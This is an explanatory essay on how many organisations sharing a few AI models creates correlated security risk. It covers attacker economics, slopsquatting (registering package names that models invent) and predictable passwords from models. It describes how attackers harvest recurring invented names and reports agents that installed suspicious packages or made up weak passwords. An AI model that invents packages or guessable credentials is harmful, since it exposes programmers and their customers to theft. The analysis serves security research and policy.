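# Correlated failure among users of the same AI foundation model as a security externality

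## Shared models, shared errors and who pays for them

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains on broad data and that many products then adapt or call. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so nearly every organisation that wants one rents it, and products in medicine, finance, education and software now rely on a handful of models. A fault in one of them can harm many organisations on the same day. The people who decide to sell or use the model have a reason to weigh that harm against the benefits if they bear its cost. When the cost falls on others and the price does not reflect it, economists call it an externality and expect the people deciding to tolerate too much of the harm.

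The model reaches the public through a chain of contracts. The provider is the company that develops the model and offers it to others. A deployer is an organisation that builds the model into its own product or work. For example, a software firm that uses a rented model to draft discharge letters for hospitals is a deployer. Each hospital is the firm's customer and has no contract with the provider. A patient who takes the wrong dose because of an error in the letter has no contract with the firm or the provider and is a third party. The hospital may well not know whose model wrote the letter, and the provider may not know that hospitals use its model.

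A small number of AI models, most of them from the US and China, support applications that affect billions of people, and a fault in one can spread to every application that depends on it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this a single point of failure in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a research review advised by experts from more than 30 countries and international bodies. They add that developers and regulators struggle to keep track of everything a given model supports, and that repairing a model already in use disrupts the organisations that rely on it. The passage explains how such failures can happen but does not estimate how often they do or what they cost. The previous year's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that there was little research on predicting or preventing them.

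Users of one model can fail together in three ways. First, an attacker may exploit an error that the model makes for everyone. Attackers want predictable errors, which the model repeats often enough for an outsider to learn by querying it. For example, if a model repeatedly recommends a software library that does not exist, an attacker can register the library's name and fill it with hostile code. Second, the provider's servers may go down, through accident or sabotage, along with every product that calls them. Third, the provider may withdraw or change the model, by choice or under legal pressure, so that the system deployers tested last month is gone or behaves differently. A provider can usually give notice of a withdrawal but not of an outage. The likelihood of an attack for money, unlike that of the other failures, depends on how many users there are to rob.

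### Correlated failure in numbers

Failures are correlated when they happen together more often than independent failures would. Suppose that 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. If the firms fail independently, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, so most years have between 7 and 13 failures. The chance of 30 or more is below one in a million.

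If all 1,000 firms instead depend on one model, and nothing else can cause a failure, then either all of them fail or none does. The expected number of failures per year is still 10, but on average no firms fail in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 fail in the remaining year. The standard deviation is about 100.

Real cases lie between independence and lockstep. If every pair of firms has a correlation of ρ, where 0 means independence and 1 means lockstep, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (1 + 999ρ). A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 3 to about 32.

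### When a coincidence becomes an externality

A small chance of 1,000 failures is probably worse for an insurer or a government than a steady ten a year, but that doesn't mean anyone has imposed a cost on anyone else. Suppose each failure costs the firm that suffers it $100,000 and hurts nobody else. The expected loss is $1,000 per firm and $1 million in total, whether or not the firms share a model. A firm that switches to the popular model does not change the other firms' risk.

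Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make a similar point about hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They argue that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people go without one whether employers share an algorithm or use different ones. This responds to critics who fear that the people a shared algorithm ranks badly will find no work anywhere. If two firms each hire one of three candidates, any given candidate has a one-in-three chance of ending up jobless, in 2 of the 6 possible orders under a shared ranking and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of orders under separate rankings. The argument is sound for hiring because the number of jobs determines how many people go without one, but it does not carry over to attacks because nothing similar fixes the number of successful break-ins. Hedden and Raghavan also concede that a varied set of algorithms can draw on more information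 than a single one of equal quality. Raghavan and Jon Kleinberg had shown in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can suit each decision-maker and still lower overall welfare. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) takes that result as the starting point of the field.

Coincidence does become costly to others when help runs short. Suppose that specialists can restore 50 firms a day. With about ten independent failures scattered over the year, each firm is back after a day, and the average year costs ten firm-days of lost work. If all 1,000 fail at once, the last 50 wait 20 days, and the total comes to 10,500 firm-days. That disaster has a 1% chance, so the expected loss is 105 firm-days a year, ten times as much, from the same expected number of failures. Each firm in the queue lengthens the wait for those behind it, and none had a reason to count that when it chose its model. (The effect can run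 the other way where one repair to the shared model restores everyone.)

Harm to third parties is an externality even when only one deployer fails. Bengio and colleagues call this a typical market failure because many harms from AI fall on people outside the transaction, which leaves companies with too little reason to invest in preventing them. Correlated failure also removes the fallback. If one hospital's system goes down, an ambulance can drive to the next hospital, but not if both hospitals run on the same model and it has failed at both.

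### The attacker's condition

The attraction of a large user base is the most distinctive of these effects, and the easiest to put into numbers. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, write the value of an attack as the profit per exploited user times the number of users affected, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building a way to use it. With the chance of success written separately, an attack pays if

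**users × chance of success × value per victim > fixed cost.**

The value per victim must be net of the cost of finding the victim and turning access into cash. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* explains that turning access into cash is often the hard part. Many attacks that work in a single case are unprofitable at scale. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing a bank password from a pet's name, which occasionally works, but finding out the names of a million people's pets would cost far more than it earned. A shared model spares the attacker this work because it makes the same error for every user, so the attacker needs to study it only once.

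Suppose that 1,000 firms deploy one provider's model. An attack that exploits a flaw in the model costs $100,000 to prepare, works against 5% of the firms and brings in $5,000 per victim. The attacker takes in 1,000 × 0.05 × $5,000 = $250,000, for a profit of $150,000. If the same firms were split equally among four providers whose models have separate flaws, each attack would reach 250 firms and bring in $62,500, less than it costs to prepare. An attacker seeking profit would then have no reason to attack, even though the models are no safer.

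In the same example, the attack breaks even at 400 users, so the firm that becomes the provider's 401st customer makes it profitable. If victims lose what the thief gains, each of the 401 can now expect to lose $250. The newcomer will consider its own $250 but has no reason to consider the $100,000 in expected losses to the other 400. These losses are the externality. In practice, attackers differ in skill and cost, so the risk rises with the number of users and does not jump at one number. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in simulated financial markets, describes the same kind of collective action problem: each deployer has an incentive to pick the most capable model available, even where a more varied mix of models would serve everyone better.

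The history of Windows and the Mac fits the condition fairly well. *Malware and Market Share* (Arce, 2016) retells an example that the security researcher Adam O'Donnell published in 2008. If Windows has 85% of computers and the Mac 4%, and the Mac stops 80% of attacks, attackers do better on Windows unless it stops more than 99%. The fixed cost mattered too. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* quotes a security specialist who thought the two systems were about equally hard to break into, but noted that criminals could buy ready-made tools for Windows and had to build their own for the Mac. Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious* reports O'Donnell's estimate that the Mac would become an attractive target at about 16% of the market if antivirus software caught 80% of attacks on Windows. The condition gives the same figure if the Mac has no protection, because attacks would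 then succeed on all of the Mac's sixth of the market and on a fifth of the other five sixths, which is also a sixth.

A large market share itself gives a platform some incentive to stay secure. In Arce's model, users leave a platform that attackers exploit too easily, so the leader has to keep spending on security to hold its share. The ratio of its share to its rival's rises only with the square root of its security advantage, so a large lead is expensive to keep.

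Splitting the market protects users only while attacks stay expensive to prepare and providers' flaws stay separate, and neither is assured. Carlini and colleagues note that attacking a program with 10,000 users costs less than attacking one with 10 million, but nowhere near 1,000 times less, which has kept criminals away from small programs. They argue that language models will lower the cost. If the $100,000 in the example falls to $50,000, attacking each of the four providers becomes profitable, and all 1,000 firms are targets again. Providers may also share flaws. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that a model distilled from a larger one, or trained to imitate it, can inherit its exploitable defects. Finally, the need for profit limits only attackers who want money, and spies or saboteurs may willingly take a loss.

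### How concentrated the market is

Three providers receive nearly all the money that companies spend on calling models from their own software. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) puts Anthropic at 55% of this spending, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 9%. If the 1,000 firms in the example were split in those proportions, the largest provider would have 550, enough to make the attack profitable, and the second largest would have 310, too few. Having several providers is therefore not enough to make the attack unprofitable if most users choose the same one.

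Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and the ranking of providers depends on who does the survey. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gave OpenAI about 56% of spending on models. The sample was 100 executives at large companies, and a16z has invested in OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. The survey looked ahead to 2026, so timing may explain some of the gap, but Menlo's figure for OpenAI a year ago was only 27%. Each firm found that a company it had backed was in the lead, but both found that one provider takes more than half of spending.

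Spending is a poor guide to how many organisations depend on a model. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses records from the payments company Ramp, in which 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. In October 2026, 44.8% of the American businesses in these records paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, while 56.8% paid for any AI at all. Since the first two figures add up to 85.4%, at least 28.6% of the businesses, about half of those paying for AI, must have paid both. These firms may be able to move their work from one model to the other in an emergency, but payment records don't show whether they can. A firm that uses the two for different jobs is exposed to errors in both.

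Having three or four providers also does not add much diversity against a capable attacker. *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) observes that if three or four pieces of software run on 90% of machines, one working attack for each puts all of those machines at risk. The paper also gives a reason for calm. Even a flaw that everyone shares usually goes unused. At the end of 2025, the US government's catalogue of software flaws known to have led to attacks had 1,484 entries, less than 0.75% of the more than 200,000 published flaws.

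### Why a provider may neglect its own customers' losses

Unlike a stranger, a deployer has a contract with the provider. The contract could make the provider pay for the deployer's losses, or the price could be lower for a riskier model. In the earlier example, 1,000 firms each stand a 1% chance of losing $100,000, so their expected losses are $1 million a year. If the provider could remove the fault for $200,000 a year, the repair would be worth making. But suppose the contract has a liability cap, which limits what the provider must pay for losses it causes to $5,000 per customer. The provider then expects to pay out only $50,000 a year, which is less than the cost of the repair, so it leaves the fault in place.

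In principle, the deployers could pay for the repair, which would cost each of them $200 and save each an expected $1,000, but they cannot easily tell whether they are getting it. Bengio and colleagues write that providers know what safety problems arose in development and how their models did in internal tests, and that much of this stays undisclosed. A buyer who cannot tell which model is safer will not pay extra for the safer one. Each deployer may also hope that the others will pay, since a repaired model protects them all. A provider that delays a release for more testing also risks losing customers to a less careful rival. The provider's incentive is therefore much the same for the deployers' losses as for a patient's injury, although the losses are not an externality in the same sense.

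Liability rules would make providers or deployers compensate people for losses their models cause. Disclosure rules would require companies to reveal defects in a model (flaw disclosure) or report which providers they rely on, directly or through suppliers (dependency disclosure). A diversity mandate would require users, or a market as a whole, to rely on more than one provider or model.

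## Invented package names and repeated passwords

The best-documented predictable errors involve computer code. Programmers build on packages, which are pieces of software that other people share through public registries. The two largest are PyPI, for the programming language Python, and npm, for JavaScript. A one-line command fetches a package by name and can immediately run its code on the programmer's computer. Anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and neither reviews a user's first upload.

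Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, called hallucinated packages. Normally the install command fails and the programmer looks for something else. In slopsquatting, the attack mentioned earlier, someone publishes hostile code under the missing name. To find such names, the attacker asks a popular model many programming questions and checks which packages in its answers are missing from the registry. Nesbitt, who writes about package registries, traces the term to a conversation in April 2025 with Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. The term adapts the name of typosquatting, an older attack that relies on people mistyping the names of real packages.

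The victims may be strangers who install the package months apart. Their failures are still correlated because they all come from the same mistake by the same model.

### How often models invent the same name

An attacker cares more about whether a model will invent the same package names again than about how many it invents. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama et al., 2024) measured both. The researchers gave 16 models questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, along with tasks that a language model had written from the descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. The researchers took package names from install commands in the answers, and also asked each model which packages its code or the task would need. They counted any name missing from the package registries' January 2024 lists as hallucinated.

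The models named 2.23 million packages, and 19.7% of them did not exist. These invented packages had 205,474 different names. The rate of invented packages averaged 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open models, which anyone can download and run.

The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each of them ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name appeared in all ten runs, and in 39% it never reappeared. An attacker can therefore find the names that recur by running the same prompts repeatedly. Guessing the names without asking a model would be much harder, because only 13.4% of the invented Python names differed from a real package's name by one or two characters, and almost half differed by six or more.

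In total, 81% of the different invented names came from only one model each, even though several of the 16 models belonged to the same families. An attacker who registered one of these names would catch only that model's users, which seems to favour a varied market. But the figure counts each name once, however often it came up, and Spracklen and colleagues found that the names several models shared were the most common ones.

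In April 2026, Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models, two from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The paper's fourth version, from November 2026, replaces all the figures in earlier versions, which had counted some real packages as invented. A Python package often has one name in the registry and another in code, so correct code can seem to name an invented package. For the new figures, Churilov checked each name against the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart.

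Across 199,840 answers from five models, 3.6% to 5.0% of each model's package mentions were to invented packages, and 2.2% to 3.4% of its answers contained at least one. DeepSeek's model, the only open one, did about as well as the others.

The lowest rate in 2024 was also 3.6%, but the two studies counted somewhat differently. Churilov took names from install commands and from the lines of code that load a package, and did not ask the models to list the packages they needed. The old questions may also have been in the newer models' training data, which would make the 2026 rates too low. And OpenAI's model, which Churilov ran on its lowest reasoning setting to save money, gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions. It is safer to conclude that the error persisted through two years of new models than that its rate stayed the same.

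All five models invented the same 104 package names. These make up less than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names in the study, but they account for 42% of the models' mentions of non-existent packages (2,699 of 6,363). The most frequent errors are therefore largely shared by all four providers, and switching providers protects a programmer much less than the small number of shared names suggests.

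Churilov suggests two reasons for the overlap. Tutorials and forum posts often call a package by an informal name, and all the providers train on much the same public text. The models may also apply a naming convention to packages that don't follow it. A provider that corrects its own model doesn't protect users of the other models, who will still install whatever an attacker has put under the shared name.

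Churilov estimates that the whole sweep for invented names cost about $1,160 in provider fees. These fees are part of the fixed cost in the attacker's condition, and one victim would cover them at the $5,000 per victim assumed earlier. The attacker must still write the malware and keep it on the registry long enough for someone to install it. DeepSeek's share of the fees was only $11, and its model's answers necessarily contained all 104 shared names, along with others that fewer models invent. An attacker with a small budget could therefore query only DeepSeek's model and still reach users of the other models, including the most expensive.

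### An accidental test of publishing the names

Churilov meant to keep the list of shared names private. PyPI's security team and Socket, a company that looks for malicious packages, received it on April 29, 2026. The next day Churilov published it by mistake in the study's public code repository and in an open archive, where it stayed until November 7. The mistake made it possible to compare published invented names with unpublished ones.

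The main comparison was between the 104 published names and 128 unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented, matched by frequency and length. Churilov fixed this plan before checking whether anyone had registered the names. Among the names with a match, people had registered none of the 87 published ones and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones, a difference of −2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.9 to +2.5). Over the whole set, people registered 1 of the 104 published names (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished names (1.1%) within about six months.

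The interval excludes an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, but it does not rule out a rise from the base rate of 1% to 3.5%, which would more than triple the number of registrations. Churilov calculates that groups of this size could reliably detect only a jump from 1% to about 10.5%.

The test was also weak, because few attackers may have seen the list. The archive had 20 downloads, and one outsider made a public copy of the repository. Outsiders could probably register only about half of the published names, since PyPI's security team had reviewed an earlier, longer list and found only 41 that outsiders could register, and Socket's review left 12 on npm. Thirteen of the names had also appeared in the paper, where more people would have seen them, and someone registered one of those. The package was empty, and one case in 13 is too few to distinguish from chance.

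The experiment gives some reason to doubt that secrecy was protecting anyone. People registered unpublished names at about the same rate as published ones, and anyone can draw up a similar list for $1,160. (Some of the registrations may have nothing to do with language models, since a programmer may think of the same name that a model invents.) Telling a registry's security team about the names therefore adds little risk, and the team can block them. But hardly anyone noticed the accident, so it cannot show whether it is safe to print a list of open names where many attackers will read it.

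### Malicious registrations and their harm

Most of the packages that people registered under these names may be harmless. Of the 25, Churilov could confirm malware in one, which npm removed. Two were empty, including one declared as a reservation of the name. The other 22 contained files that Churilov did not inspect. If these names come up as often as the other invented ones, by November roughly one answer in 3,400 would have pointed to a package that someone had registered after the model invented its name. That is a small risk for a single programmer, but Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, estimate that models complete tens of millions of pieces of code a day.

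The five models also suggested at least 23 package names that had once hosted malware, which the registries had since removed. This doesn't prove that the attackers got those names from a model, since some may have been ordinary typosquats. Typosquats would work just as well on a model that misspells a package name the way a person does.

The first good evidence that people would install an invented package came from a test by the security researcher Bar Lanyado. Willison (2024) describes how Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several models, noticed that one invented name kept recurring, and published a harmless package under it. The package had 30,000 downloads in three months. Automatic scanners and mirrors also download new packages, so certainly fewer people than that fell for it. But Spracklen and colleagues note that other software came to depend on the package, which scanners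 would not cause.

AI agents, which run commands on their own, can spread an invented name without anyone reading it. *Slopsquatting Evolution* (2026), an article by the security company Xygeni, describes a case from January 2026. An AI had written instructions for other agents that mentioned an npm package called react-codeshift, which did not exist. Nobody had reviewed the instructions, and the name spread to 237 code repositories as people copied the project. Agents were still trying to install the package every day when the researcher Charlie Eriksen found the name and registered it before an attacker could.

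Xygeni also reports a malicious npm package that models name instead of a real code-cleanup tool. Blaine's *Slopsquatting* puts its downloads at about 233 a week in early 2026, which is low for npm, and not every download infects a machine.

The largest incident has the weakest evidence linking it to AI. In August 2026, attackers published nearly 800 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours. The packages infected Windows, Mac and Linux computers as soon as a program loaded them, and installed software for stealing data and controlling the machine remotely. In the headline *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, Loupia (2026) attributes the campaign to AI hallucinations. The package names were plausible, as invented names are, but that alone doesn't show that a model had ever suggested them, because typosquatters also choose plausible names.

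Researchers have shown that the attack can do more than these incidents suggest. Kovacs (2026), in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, reports a demonstration in which invented names led popular AI assistants to run an attacker's code. But counts of packages, downloads and repositories are a poor guide to how many machines attackers took over or how much money anyone lost. Spracklen and colleagues cite a figure of 245,000 malicious packages found in open registries in 2023 alone. Confirmed cases of slopsquatting are very few by comparison. The evidence that models make the error predictably is much stronger than the evidence that attackers have made money from it.

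### Who could stop it, and who loses

Checking that a package exists before installing it gives little protection. The check catches an invented name only while nobody has registered it, when it can do no harm. Once an attacker registers the name, the package passes the check. Spracklen and colleagues call this an illusion of verification, and add that attackers can write convincing documentation to fool programmers who look more closely.

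*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) encountered the problem with small models of the kind that people run on their own computers. The study's software flagged 179 package recommendations as suspect, and half of them pointed to packages that already existed on PyPI. It flagged these for signs such as a missing link to the source code, so some may be neglected projects rather than traps. *Importing Phantoms* (2025), an earlier study of the same error, uses a stricter rule that counts a package as hallucinated if it was first registered after the model's training data ended. The model could not have learned of such a package, so its appearance in an answer is a coincidence or an attack. As a safety check, the rule would catch new traps but also flag some legitimate new packages.

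Providers can reduce invented package names at the source. Spracklen and colleagues retrained a small DeepSeek model on answers without invented packages, and its hallucination rate fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its score on a standard programming test also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%. A less invasive method, retrieval, looks up descriptions of real packages and adds them to the prompt. It cut the hallucination rate of another small model, CodeLlama, from 26.3% to 13.4%. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a similar reduction for Python across eight small models, from 24.7% to 11.5%, but three of the other defences in the study made hallucination worse. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes changing how a model picks each next piece of text, a step that providers fully control and customers usually cannot change.

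These experiments used small open models, so they don't show what a fix would cost a leading provider, though another result suggests it might not cost much. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether particular packages were real, three of them recognised their own inventions more than 75% of the time. A provider could run the same check before the answer reaches the user, using some extra computing. The researchers told OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral AI about their findings, and all four replied that they would consider them for future models, which doesn't commit them to any change.

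**Registries** can block a name for the users of every model at once. PyPI refuses some names and treats certain spelling variants as the same name. On npm, an organisation can own a prefix that nobody else can publish under. After removing malware, npm can put a placeholder under the name so that no one else takes it. Registries can also see which invented names people try to install, because their logs record every failed request. Nesbitt points out that attackers could use the same logs to choose which names to register, so a registry has to protect them.

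Blocking is attractive because a small set of names accounts for many of the errors. PyPI could reserve the 88 Python names among the 104 shared ones, which account for 2,490 of the 6,363 hallucinated mentions in Churilov's study, or 39%. The list would need updating as models change, and a legitimate programmer might want one of the names. Reserving shared names would also not address the many names that only one model invents, which that model's provider is better placed to handle. Reporting the names can be difficult too. Churilov found that npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and that its support page led to a reward programme that did not suit academic findings.

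Deployers that build coding assistants can make the assistant ask a person before it installs anything new, or let it install only from a private collection of vetted packages. These controls also work when the bad name does not come from the model. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* described agents that installed packages under unclaimed names that appeared in companies' own documentation, which improving the model's memory for package names would not have prevented. Researchers had found such references on 120 web domains.

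Users can check every package themselves, but this defence takes the most work in total. If 100,000 programmers each checked ten new packages a year and spent one minute on each, they would spend almost 17,000 hours a year, and a well-made malicious package would still fool many of them. Reserving 88 names might take a registry's staff a few days.

The losses fall mainly on the people who would find them hardest to prevent. The programmer who installs the package may lose passwords and data, and the employer has to clean up. If the malware gets into a product, the product's customers suffer too, although they chose neither the model nor the package. The provider loses at most some reputation, and only if someone traces the package back to its model. The registry has to deal with the errors of other companies' models but earns nothing from those models. Neither the provider nor the registry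 bears much of the loss, so neither has a strong reason to prevent it, although between them they could do so most easily.

### Passwords that repeat

Models also repeat themselves when they ought to be random. For *Vibe Password Generation* (2026), the security company Irregular asked several models for passwords. Given the prompt "Please generate a password" in 50 separate conversations, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced only 30 different passwords, and one of them came up 18 times. At that rate, two people who made this request independently would have about a 13% chance (0.36²) of both receiving that password.

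Each password looks strong because it mixes capitals, small letters, digits and symbols, and common strength meters rated one of them excellent. The meters rate a password by its visible characters, as if each had been picked at random. A language model picks likely characters, so its passwords are easier to guess than their ratings suggest.

Security specialists measure unpredictability as entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit, and each further bit doubles the number of equally likely outcomes, so n bits correspond to 2ⁿ possibilities. A character drawn at random from a set of 70 has log₂ 70, or about 6.13 bits, and a password of 16 such characters has about 98. When some outcomes are likelier than others, the entropy is lower. The formula is

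**H = −Σ p log₂ p,**

where p is the probability of each outcome and the sum runs over all of them.

More than half of Claude's passwords began with the same letter, so Irregular put the entropy of the first character at only 2.08 bits. The figures for every position added up to 27 bits, or about 134 million possible passwords, which an ordinary computer can try in seconds. A truly random password of the same length would have about 3 × 10²⁹ possibilities. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Irregular used the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next character. It estimated that a 20-character password had about 20 bits of entropy, or a million possibilities, when it should have had more than 120 bits.

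The figure for Claude probably overstates how strong its passwords are. Adding up the entropy of each position treats the characters as independent, but Claude's tend to come in fixed sequences. Entropy is also an average, and an attacker can start with the most common password. In the 50 conversations, a single guess would have been right 36% of the time. A random password that easy to guess would have about 1.5 bits of entropy. Irregular's estimate of seconds assumes that the attacker has stolen a scrambled copy of the password and can make unlimited guesses. A website that locks an account after five wrong attempts would prevent that kind of guessing, but it would not stop an attacker whose first guess is often right.

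These results come from a small sample. With 50 conversations, the true frequency of Claude's most common password could be from about 24% to 50%. The estimate for GPT-5.2 comes from a single answer. Irregular used one short request, but people may specify a length or mention the website, which would change the result. Irregular also accessed Claude through a service that omits the standing instructions in Anthropic's own app.

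The main test set the model's temperature, which controls how often it picks less likely text, to 0.7. Raising it to 1.0, the highest Anthropic allows, didn't reduce the repetition much. The most common password still came up twice in ten attempts, compared with all ten at a temperature of zero.

The other models' passwords also followed patterns. Almost all of GPT-5.2's began with a lowercase v, and 41 of the 50 from Google's Gemini 3 Flash began with an upper- or lowercase K. But these models hardly ever repeated a whole password, so the 36% figure applies to only one version of Claude. Splitting the market among several providers would give little protection here, because an attacker who didn't know which model a victim had used could try the most common passwords from all three providers with only a few extra guesses.

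Coding agents matter more than chat because they can choose a password without anyone asking for one. An agent setting up a database can run a standard program that generates an unpredictable password, which takes a single line. Irregular found that agents often made up the password instead. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually made up its passwords when it ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and usually used a proper generator on Opus 4.6. But asking it to "suggest" rather than "generate" a password brought the old behaviour back, and an agent built on Gemini responded the same way. OpenAI's agent, running on GPT-5.3-Codex, used a generator only some of the time. Because behaviour changed so much between two versions of Claude Opus, these results may not hold for later models.

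Passwords of this kind are already in circulation. Irregular searched the code-sharing site GitHub for fragments typical of them and found dozens of matches, including test code and setup instructions. Some of these passwords may not protect anything valuable. The company says such passwords could be attacked but does not report a break-in.

Repeated passwords are much easier to prevent than invented packages. The provider only has to make its agents call a random generator whenever they need a password, without teaching the model any facts or keeping a list up to date. This change protects all the provider's users, adds almost no expense, and has no obvious side effect on the quality of the code. A deployer can do nearly as well by replacing passwords the model makes up before they reach the finished program. Irregular recommends such technical controls over written instructions, which the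 agent may not follow.

Websites can play a role for passwords similar to the one a registry plays for package names. They can reject the passwords that models generate most often, as many already reject "123456". This works only for passwords that repeat exactly, and it does not protect a database inside a company.

A person who asks a model for a password can use a free or cheap password manager instead. That does not help a programmer who asked an agent for a working database and never saw the password. If an attacker guesses it, the programmer's employer and the customers whose records were in the database lose their data. Those customers had no way to check the password or to know that a model had generated it.

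## The 2003 dispute over Microsoft's dominance

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that Microsoft's near-monopoly on desktop operating systems endangered society, because a flaw in Windows was a flaw in almost everyone's computer. They cited estimates that put Microsoft's market share at 94% or more.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had spoken out against Microsoft during the American antitrust case, published the report. The lead author, Daniel Geer, was chief technical officer of the security company @stake, which dismissed him over the report. According to the digital rights group EDRi, @stake explained that it had not approved the report and disagreed with it.

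Geer and colleagues worried most about cascades, in which each infected computer attacks others. They named four recent outbreaks: ILOVEYOU, Nimda, Slammer and SoBig. Nimda and Slammer were worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. They spread fast because the next computer usually had the same flaws as the last. Spare computers protect an organisation against random breakdowns, but a worm that can infect the original can also infect an identical spare.

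Geer's *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, from 2005, shows how small a risk to each computer can start a cascade. Suppose a company has n computers, each has a chance x of catching an infection from outside, and one infection is enough to bring down the rest. The company avoids infection with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. With 5,000 computers, this probability falls to one half when x is about 1 in 7,200.

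Geer and colleagues argued that lock-in kept users who feared worms from leaving Windows. Microsoft had tied Office closely to Windows, and anyone who exchanged documents with Office users needed Office too. Without lock-in, the threat of losing users would have pushed Microsoft to improve its security.

The claim in *CyberInsecurity* about the quality of Windows is weaker. The paper estimated that Windows would have 15 to 35 times as many flaws as competing systems, but it based this on Windows having about 4 to 6 times as much code, and roughly squared that ratio instead of counting flaws.

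### The 50% limit and the other remedies

Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the installed computers in a critical industry or in government, though the limit would not have applied to consumers. They expected the limit to remove the risk of monoculture, but the attacker's condition suggests that it would not. The attack in the earlier example broke even at 400 users. If the 1,000 firms split evenly between two systems, each system has 500 users and both are worth attacking. The attacker makes less profit, but just as many firms become victims.

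Geer's 2005 article cites research by Sean Gorman in which the danger rose sharply once 43% of a network's computers ran the same platform, a share below the proposed limit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Risks Associated with IT Monoculture Needs Further Examination* notes that there is still no agreed measure or threshold for a monoculture.

Most of the other remedies aimed to make it easier to leave Microsoft. The company would have to publish the specifications that other programs need to work with the main parts of Windows and Office, support the development of alternatives to its components, and agree on future specifications with other manufacturers. Geer and colleagues also suggested barring Microsoft from releasing Office for any one system until comparable versions for Linux and the Mac were ready. Alternatively, Microsoft could document how its Exchange mail server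 communicates so that competitors could build compatible products. Geer and colleagues saw little value in splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company, because that would create two monopolies and leave users as locked in as before.

"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" also argued that a company that maintains a monoculture by locking users in is responsible when the monoculture fails. It called for letting users sue over harm from security flaws, a remedy that economists have since studied in models of software liability.

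### Which attacks diversity stops

A few years later, the US Air Force was doing the opposite of what Geer and colleagues had recommended, requiring all new desktop computers to run virtually the same software. Its chief information officer's staff asked for advice, and in October 2007 the Cornell computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider brought together experts from universities, industry and the National Security Agency (NSA). The workshop's report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), advised the Air Force to go ahead, provided that it also invested in other defences. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) then presented the argument, which depends on the kind of attack, to a wider audience.

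**Configuration attacks** exploit mistakes in how a computer is set up, such as a setting that lets strangers in. Uniformity helps prevent these mistakes because experts can work out one safe configuration, lock it and copy it to every machine. In a varied network, somebody will probably misconfigure at least one machine. Workshop participants believed that configuration attacks were the most common kind, but they had no data and suggested that the NSA could check.

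**Technology attacks** exploit errors in the software itself, and a monoculture makes them worse. Birman and Schneider's solution was to use the same software everywhere but automatically vary each copy. Windows Vista, for example, placed parts of the operating system at random locations in memory, so an attack that relies on finding something at a particular location fails on most machines. The defence does not always work, and it often turns a break-in into a crash, which is still a serious problem for an air force that needs its computers running.

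**Trust attacks** start from one compromised machine and exploit other machines' trust in it. Diversity can help these attackers. Suppose that each kind of system has an independent 10% chance of containing a flaw the attacker can use, and that breaking into any machine gives access to the whole network. A network with one kind of system then has a 10% chance of being compromised. With two kinds, the chance is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, and with four it is 34%. The workshop recommended limiting how far machines trust each other, which would make diversity safer.

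The computer scientist David Parnas reached a similar view in a column in CACM's *Inside Risks Columns, 2007*. He explained that two pumps from different manufacturers are more reliable than one if either can do the job alone, the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely, their designs differ substantially, and they work well together. He doubted that computer systems met these conditions. For example, an office where half the staff use Macs does not keep working normally when the other half's computers fail.

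### One fix protects every user

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later had second thoughts. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, points out that the Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million computers out of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with the same operating system still differed in their firewalls, antivirus software and settings, and companies could develop and distribute fixes quickly. Ten million infected computers are still a lot, but they were less than 1% of the possible victims, whereas a blight can kill a whole crop.

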